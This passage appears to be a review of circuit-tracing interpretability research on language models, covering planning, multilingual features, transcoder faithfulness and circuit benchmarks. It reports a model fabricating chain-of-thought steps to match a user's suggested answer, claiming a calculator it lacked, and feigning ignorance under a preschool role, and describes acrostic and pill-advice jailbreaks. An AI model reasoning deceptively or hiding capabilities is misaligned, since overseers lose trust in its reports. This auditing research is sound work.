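If the model plans, the planned word should also affect the words that lead up to it. To test this, the researchers had the model write the whole line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit". In 500 samples without intervention, the line usually ended in "habit", "it" or "rabbit". When they suppressed the planned words and added "green", 73% of lines ended in "green", including "freeing it from the garden's green". They repeated the experiment on 25 random poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

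Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but how often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The CLT may have missed these features in the rest, or the model may sometimes improvise.

### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. An auditor would like to know whether the written steps produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three prompts that each ask for the floor of a number, the largest whole number that does not exceed it.

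One prompt was to compute the floor of 5 × √0.64. The model wrote that the square root is 0.8 and the answer is 4. In the graph for the digit 8, features for taking a square root combined with features for 64, so the computation matched the written step.

In another prompt, the user asked for the floor of 5 × cos(23423), which the model cannot work out directly, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The graph for the digit 8 in 0.8 led back to the user's 4 and to the 5 the model was about to multiply by. The model had divided the user's answer by 5 to find a cosine that would fit.

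The model gave the digit 8 a probability of 67% at this point. Suppressing any one of the five groups of features in the circuit made another digit more likely than 8. The researchers also changed the user's suggestion to 1, 2 and 3, and each time the written reasoning arrived at the suggested number. When they made the same changes to the square-root prompt, the final answer stayed at 4, although the model wavered before reaching it.

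The remaining prompt asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and answered −5. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. That absence is weaker evidence than the division by 5, since the model might have done some of the calculation in parts the CLT doesn't capture.

By changing the suggestion, an auditor could have found that the answer follows it. The graph also shows, from a single prompt, how the model used the suggestion. However, the researchers chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often lacks. They also could not explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because their method does not trace what makes attention heads attend to a token.

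Written explanations can also be wrong when nobody has suggested an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum at about 92, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

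### Deciding whether it knows the answer

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. In the graph, features that are active in any conversation with a user feed into a group of "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be the default. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

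This circuit may explain some made-up answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline a question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

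A model can also decline to answer when it does know the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It answered "I don't know!", although it simplified the root correctly without the preschool instruction. The graph connected "preschool student" to features for speaking as a child, which strengthened the features for an unknown answer. An auditor checking whether a model hides what it can do would want to distinguish this kind of "I don't know" from real ignorance. The result comes from one prompt, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

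### Why most prompts gave no clear answer

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published cases from these successes. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but not how common they are. Even the successful attribution graphs cover only a small part of what the model does on a prompt.

Much of the difficulty comes from the limits that Ameisen and colleagues described. Error nodes interrupt the trace, the graph leaves out inactive features, and the method doesn't explain attention patterns. These limits can matter a lot, as shown by an attempted jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence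 with "However".

The graph showed why the model did not refuse at once. Separate features had each promoted part of the word "bomb", and the model had not represented the idea of a bomb before writing the word. But the graph could not show why the model still did not refuse after writing it, because the features that would have caused a refusal were mostly inactive. The researchers compared the prompt with a direct request and guessed that the model had not yet connected "bomb" with the request for instructions. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point could make the model refuse immediately.

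The graph was misleading about the refusal itself. It suggested that features for the start of a sentence promote the word "However". When the researchers switched these features off but kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without "However". When they let the attention patterns change as well, the model kept complying. The refusal therefore depended on these features, but an auditor who relied on the test with fixed attention patterns would have concluded that they affect only its wording.

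Other graphs are hard to read. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its graph contained features for two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether the model was using the question to decide between them. The graph for a pregnant patient was clearer. Given her symptoms, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and the graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Suppressing those features changed the suggested question.

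A trained reader usually understands a good graph within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

### Planning in Qwen-3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used per-layer transcoders to test whether open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters also plan. It sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word will fit. Reading a future word from a model's activations satisfies neither condition, since the model might not be using that information.

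The simplest task requires the model to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", "an" is correct only if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models in between improved steadily with size. On a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they found the answer but failed to use it in time to choose the right verb.

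In the graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Switching off such planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activations by five corrected many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models already choose by default. The effect on "an" was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed. This suggests that the planned word acts through intermediate features, not only because its own direction promotes "an".

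The results for rhyming couplets differed from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers generated 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its graphs showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound.

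To test for planning directly, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those of another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the rhyme had not adapted to it. With steering still on, the model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words of its original line as after the words it wrote under steering. In a few cases, larger models did choose the words of a short phrase, such as "in the night", to fit a word they were about to use.

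Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, but the two studies also differ in method. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder and steered towards whole words, while the Qwen-3 study used per-layer transcoders and steered towards sounds. A sound fits many possible words, so the model has less to adapt the rest of the line to. Within the Qwen-3 family, where every model was given the same tests, planning did increase with size.

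### Shared features across languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found 27 multilingual features across the three graphs, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. English still had a special role, since many of the shared features promoted English words more strongly than their translations.

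Claude's training data is not public, so these graphs cannot show whether the shared features depend on how much English the model has read. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied that amount. They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 20% to 90%. Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and four had 4 layers and about 68 million. The researchers trained CLTs on these models and scored every feature by how evenly it responds to the five languages:

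H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is language l's share of the text sequences on which feature f is active. After rescaling, the score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language and 1 for a feature that responds equally to all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, regardless of how much of the training data was English. A model trained only on the other four languages showed the same pattern, so shared features do not require English. Llama-3.2 1B also showed this rise and fall, but the 4-layer models did not, possibly because they are too small.

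A few features in the late layers, each active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language, help determine the language of the output. Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those of another. Words in the new language then ranked much higher among the model's predictions, but the correct word usually came first only after further changes. The researchers trace part of the models' weakness in Arabic to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and often breaks Arabic words into small fragments. The first few layers then have to reassemble these fragments before the model can use the words' meaning.

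### Tracing from an image to a word

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that accepts images as well as text. A separate vision encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words. The team trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips.

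The researchers showed Gemma a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". In the graph, features for the look of a planet led to features for Mars, and from around layer 20 some features combined a thing's appearance with its name. When the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars and added those for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. They made these changes in the replacement model rather than in Gemma itself, so the result is weaker evidence about Gemma than Lindsey and colleagues' interventions are about Claude.

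The most useful case for an auditor is an error, in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. The graph had a direct path from visual features for a hand to features for the number 5, and the team found no feature for six of anything. On another image they did find features that respond to groups of three objects, so the model has some ability to count what it sees. The team suspects that the vision encoder did not pass on the extra finger clearly enough, but can't confirm this because the graphs begin at the encoder's output.

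Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, but computing the examples needed to interpret its roughly 1,000 features took another 20 hours of chip time. Yang and colleagues still identified the circuits by hand, which made it hard to measure how often the method succeeds.

### What has been scaled

Circuit tracing has scaled furthest in model size. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, and Anthropic has since drawn attribution graphs for newer Claude models, as a later section describes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies open models of up to 14 billion parameters and notes that circuit studies of open models above 8 billion are still rare. Harrasse and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for models of 10 billion parameters or more.

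Most of the cases above use prompts of a sentence or two, and the longest are paragraph-long medical descriptions. Agents work with far more text, including files, tool results and their own earlier steps. Graphs of such long prompts would be slower to compute and harder to read.

Long reasoning poses a separate problem because each graph explains a single output token. In the cosine example, the researchers could choose the digit 8 because the rest of the argument depended on it. A long chain of thought may have no such token, or hundreds. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes a related problem with methods that only try to identify which parts of the prompt mattered. On long reasoning, these methods become extremely slow and tend to attribute the output to the model's own intermediate text instead of the original prompt.

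Researchers have traced behaviours from arithmetic and rhyme to refusals and diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a model with a planted goal, which the section on auditing games covers. But in nearly all of these cases, the researchers could point to one word or digit that needed explaining. A hidden aim might instead affect many small choices, none of them suspicious alone. The Qwen-3 study suggests starting the trace from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, but few researchers have tried this.

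## When a traced circuit gives the right answer by the wrong route

A replacement model can reach the original model's answer by different steps. This matters when an auditor wants to know how the original model got its answer, for instance whether it calculated a sum or recalled it. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation as well as its output. Nobody knows the full computation of a commercial model, so the clearest evidence about faithfulness comes from toy networks whose circuits researchers know in advance.

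### A two-step circuit redrawn as one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and a residual stream. Layer 0 has four neurons:

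e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only when both pairs differ. The true circuit therefore has two steps. It computes the differences from the inputs, then the answer from the differences.

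The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of these features each detect one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four each detect that one of the pairs is equal, and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

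The CLT has replaced a two-step circuit with two separate one-step circuits, one from the inputs to the differences and another from the inputs straight to the answer. A graph drawn from it would show no link between the differences and the answer. The real network depends on that link, and the network stopped working when the researchers cut the connection between its layers. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps. Their layer-1 features could have read the raw inputs, which are still in the residual stream, but used only e, f, g and h.

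### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

A CLT's training loss favors accurate reconstruction and few active features, and neither term depends on whether the CLT preserves the intermediate steps. The sparsity term also adds little penalty when an early feature writes to many layers, because a feature's penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, one in each layer, would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty then levels off, so extra decoder vectors add even less to an active feature's penalty.

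A lookup table needs more features than a step-by-step computation because it needs an entry for every case. But the penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input, and most of the table's entries are inactive on most inputs.

Lange and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each layer's decoder vector separately and adding up the results, so that a feature writing to four layers would be penalized as much as four features. They had not tested this. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. The researchers also suggested letting each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

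### Signs of the same problem in real models

If CLTs favour shortcuts, they should use more features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that layer 0 of their CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, trained jointly on the same data, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer in CLT graphs came from features in layers 0 and 1, while in per-layer transcoder graphs the contributions built up steadily with depth.

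But an uneven spread can have other causes, so an auditor can't tell from feature counts alone whether a CLT has skipped a step. *Cross-Layer TopK* let a CLT for Qwen3-8B spread its active features freely over 36 layers. An even split would have given each layer 10 per token. The last layer had only 0.9 on average, and layer 3 had 13.8 even though it is easy to reconstruct. Both figures fit the shortcut explanation, but the peak was in layer 16, among the middle layers that are hardest to reconstruct.

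The most concrete evidence comes from the MIT licence, a standard free-software licence. Gemma-2 2B predicts the word "sell" after the licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. The verb features seem to be general. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts with lists of verbs and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up.

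The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph. Its "sell" features drew mainly on features in layers 0 and 1, most of which identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. An auditor checking whether the model had simply memorised the licence would therefore conclude from the CLT that it had, but from the per-layer transcoders that general grammar also played a part. The steering results suggest that the CLT left out something real, but do not show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues accept that some of the intermediate steps in that graph may be artefacts of the transcoders.

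One commenter thought the example showed only that this particular CLT had missed a feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because the loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of this in their Zagreb and Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other in turn, but the CLT graph shows none of this.

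### A transcoder that memorises what the model has not

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, studied a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution, with separate features for the positive and negative side of each number. Olah then added one repeated input, p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p. The network being explained has no such mechanism. The transcoder memorised p because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The effect grew with more repetition and with stronger sparsity pressure.

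In the Boolean network, the CLT skipped a step between layers. Olah's transcoder goes wrong within a single layer, so comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders would not reveal the error. This error also depends on repeated data. Software licences recur often on the web, so both problems could affect the MIT licence example.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, a small change to the first number in p changes only the first output. The memorised feature would change all three. Olah therefore penalised the difference between the two Jacobians:

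‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

This removed the memorised feature, but some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. For larger models, Olah does not expect or want an exact match, because superposition probably blurs the model's own Jacobian.

### How researchers score a circuit

The usual measure is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, write it as

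f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a measure of behaviour, such as the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on m, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. Researchers call this score "faithfulness", but it measures only the output.

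On the Boolean network, the CLT can give the right answer by a very different route from the real network's. A simplified version of the CLT's lookup table has four features, one for each input that makes the output true. With true coded as 1 and false as −1, the feature for a and c true and b and d false is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for that input and 0 for the other 15. The table below compares the sum of the four features with the real network's answer.

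| Test | Real network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 ordinary inputs | correct | correct |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, with e held at 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lookup table recovers all of the behaviour on ordinary inputs, so f = 1. Its attribution graph would also have perfect completeness and replacement scores, because there are no reconstruction errors. But holding e at 0 removes the answer from the real network and doesn't affect the lookup table, which never uses e. Another comment on the study argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as it does in the last row. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods.

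Wang and colleagues added two further criteria in their study of indirect objects. If F is the average score of a circuit C or of the full model M, a circuit is complete when, for every subset K of its parts,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

In other words, the circuit and the model should suffer equally from the same damage. A circuit is minimal when every part v matters in at least some condition, so that for some subset K of the other parts,

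|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why completeness is needed. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model's output perfectly, and so does one with only B, so a researcher can't choose between them by looking for the smallest faithful circuit. But if the researcher removes A from both the A-only circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works through B. Only the circuit with both nodes is complete. It is also minimal by the definition above, because each node matters once the other is removed.

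A full test of completeness has to try every subset, and the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million, so researchers test only some of them. They can also make the same change in the replacement model and the original and compare the results, as in the second row of the table and Ameisen and colleagues' tests of their CLTs.

### What the benchmarks found

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides a common set of tasks for comparing discovery methods. Its circuit track covers four tasks, including indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It measures f for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and computes two averages. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is higher for circuits that help the model perform well. The second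 is the distance between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave like the model. The second should matter more to an auditor, since the behaviour being audited may be undesirable.

The best of the original methods either estimated effects from gradients or learned which parts to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a leading gradient method, estimates the effects of connections between heads and MLP layers in the same way that Marks and colleagues estimated the effects of features. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the distance between EAP's circuits and the model was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But the distance was 0.29 when researchers used average values as the "off" setting instead of values from an altered prompt.

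Arad and colleagues then ran an open competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several discovery methods, and another repeated the discovery on resampled data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. Their methods matched or beat the earlier ones on most of the tasks they entered, but the second team's method had a distance of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third team's method had a distance of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. An auditor can't assume a method that works on one model and task will work on another.

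A high score on the benchmark also doesn't show that a method has found the right parts. The benchmark includes a test on InterpBench, a set of models with known circuits. EAP with average values scored 0.78 on this test. EAP-IG-inputs, a more elaborate version, scored 0.71, although it does much better on most of the distance measures. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined this mismatch using 1,680 circuits that four discovery methods produced across 14 tasks. Even among circuits of the same size from the same method, the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on behaviour the researchers had held out for testing.

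The score can be unstable for other reasons. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with EAP on ordinary indirect-object prompts with two people scored only 0.07 on such prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt on which a measure of unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 as the circuit grew. The paper attributes most such bad scores to how the measure interacts with the spread of the connections' importance scores, not to important connections missing from the circuit.

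### Many circuits for one behaviour

Better scores would not help if several explanations earned perfect scores. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons had learned to compute XOR, and it contained 85 different circuits that each did the task perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, the researchers could read each circuit as 535.8 different combinations of logic gates, all consistent with its activations.

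They also tried the opposite approach, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for the neurons that carry it out. They swapped values between inputs and checked that the algorithm and the network changed in the same way. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. More than one explanation can therefore pass even tests that intervene on the network's internal values.

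As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow these to a single explanation either.

The implications for language models are less clear. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model performs a vast number of tasks with the same weights, which may rule out many alternative explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to remove the problem.

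If two circuits both predict what a model will do after an intervention, an engineer who wants to control that behaviour can use either. But an auditor who has to say whether the model reasons honestly or works backwards from a user's suggestion needs a single explanation, because the two circuits support different verdicts.

### Comparing results with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper cites similar results in AI, such as SAEs producing features that look interpretable from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

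Its proposed control is to run the same method on many random versions of the network and count how often they score as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks. If 3 of 100 match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

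The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes for positive or negative film reviews beat chance at every layer of the language model BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only in the middle layers. BERT's other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers, so a successful probe there is poor evidence that the model computed it.

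These experiments did not test circuits, and the control must be adapted for circuits. A random network usually can't do the task, so the denominator of f may be close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, gives no score in that case. It also compares each circuit with random circuits of the same size in the trained model, repeats the discovery on resampled data and reports results for several kinds of ablation. An auditor should expect at least these checks, run on prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

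However, none of them would have caught the lookup table in the Boolean network. To catch it, the auditor needs to intervene on each intermediate step that the conclusion depends on, in both the original model and the replacement. If a graph from a CLT shows no intermediate step, the auditor needs to test that absence separately, for example with per-layer transcoders or by cutting the connection between the relevant layers.

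*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence equally well, not just the one their method returned. In the example with two nodes, the output alone supports only the claim that either node is sufficient. Forcing each node to 1 in turn while the input is 0 rules out both single-node circuits. The real output becomes 1 each time, but a circuit with only one of the nodes still predicts 0 when the other is forced. In a language model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. Until someone finds them, an auditor can rely only on predictions that all the remaining explanations share.

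## From one prompt to many: automatic labels and connections that hold across prompts

A trained person needs an hour or two to read one attribution graph, which explains one token of one answer. An auditor who wants to know how a model usually behaves would need many graphs. Some researchers have had language models read them. Others have looked for connections between features that hold on every prompt, so that nobody has to rediscover them in each graph.

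### Having a language model group the features

Much of the work of reading a graph is grouping features that play the same role. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this for graphs of Gemma-2 2B built from per-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. It then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the prompt and Gemma's top three predictions, and sorts them into named groups. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, then merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. The researchers instructed it to keep features for a concept, such as Texas, separate from features that promote the word "Texas", and to leave nearly all grammar and punctuation features ungrouped.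 A graph with 40–80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with 585 costs about 60 cents.

The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. One language model wrote a description of each group, and another judged how well the description fitted, using two tests. In the feature test, the judge saw ten feature descriptions and had to pick the only one that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate features in the group.

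| Grouping | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini because it formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the judge reads. People can also consider where a feature sits in the graph and what it connects to. The text test is fairer, and people and GPT-5 mini do about equally well on it. Neither test checks whether the features in a group do the same job inside the model.

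A further experiment comes closer to that. It used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is", where a good annotation should include a group of features for the unstated middle step, here Alabama. GPT-5 mini found this group for 97 prompts. It missed the relevant features for two, and for the remaining prompt, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

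In that experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. To search without a target, they annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the ten it selected. Two were interesting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and Gemma went on to produce "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead, but confirming this would require an intervention.

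Patel and colleagues tested one small model and one annotator, mostly on short factual prompts. Their method ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. People also choose labels that are too broad when they label features from example texts. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature stood for any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this only because they could run every two-digit addition through the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by testing how features respond to new prompts about the same concepts and grouping the features by their responses.

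### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group the parts of a circuit by what activates them and what they do to the output. Their circuits consist of MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, an approach that the next section covers. For each neuron on each prompt, they calculate two lists:

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to logit j = m × ∂zⱼ/∂m

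Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and zⱼ is the logit of a likely next token. The first list estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer. Both can span the whole prompt, which matters because the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

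To compare two neurons, the researchers take the cosine similarity p of their input lists and q of their output lists, set negative values to zero, and combine them:

s = 2pq / (p + q)

If two neurons respond to the same words (p = 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (q = −0.5), s is 0, whereas a plain average of p and q would be 0.2. They average s over all the prompts on which both neurons appear and use a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. At most 0.1% of the pairs within these groups had completely opposed effects, compared with 10% or more for standard clustering methods.

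One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's scores from the description alone. The correlation between predicted and real scores measures how good the description is. On eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas prompt, the language model's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.774 on average, against 0.779 for a human expert's. Its descriptions of the outputs scored 0.812, against the expert's 0.648. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because each of its descriptions was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

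Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a jailbreak. In the prompt, a user complains that the model's diet advice has been ridiculous, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check which one to take. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Without intervention, 28% of the answers to the original prompt were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills", which ADAG had labelled "pills safety redirect", raised the harmful share to 88%. Doubling the activations of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. An auditor could learn from this that a word unrelated to medicine helps the jailbreak succeed.

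Other labels were misleading. Switching off the group called "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful answers to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them to 56%. Both labels suggest the opposite effect, so an auditor would have to test each group before relying on its name. The method also isn't fully automatic, since the researchers choose the number of groups by hand. It does not trace why attention heads attend where they do.

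### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Even with good labels, an auditor has to combine the graphs of many prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a shared core in graphs for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness. Over 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed in their details, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6–21 times as often as a random feature. Graphs don't always share a core. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

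The alternative is to start from the weights. The virtual weights in an attribution graph depend on the prompt because they include routes through attention heads. The direct route through the residual stream always has the same weight:

V(i→j) = ( Σ dᵢ(ℓ) ) · eⱼ

Here dᵢ(ℓ) is the vector that feature i writes to layer ℓ, eⱼ is the encoder vector of feature j, and the sum runs from feature i's layer to the one before feature j's. Calculating V for every pair of features would give a map of their direct connections that holds for any prompt.

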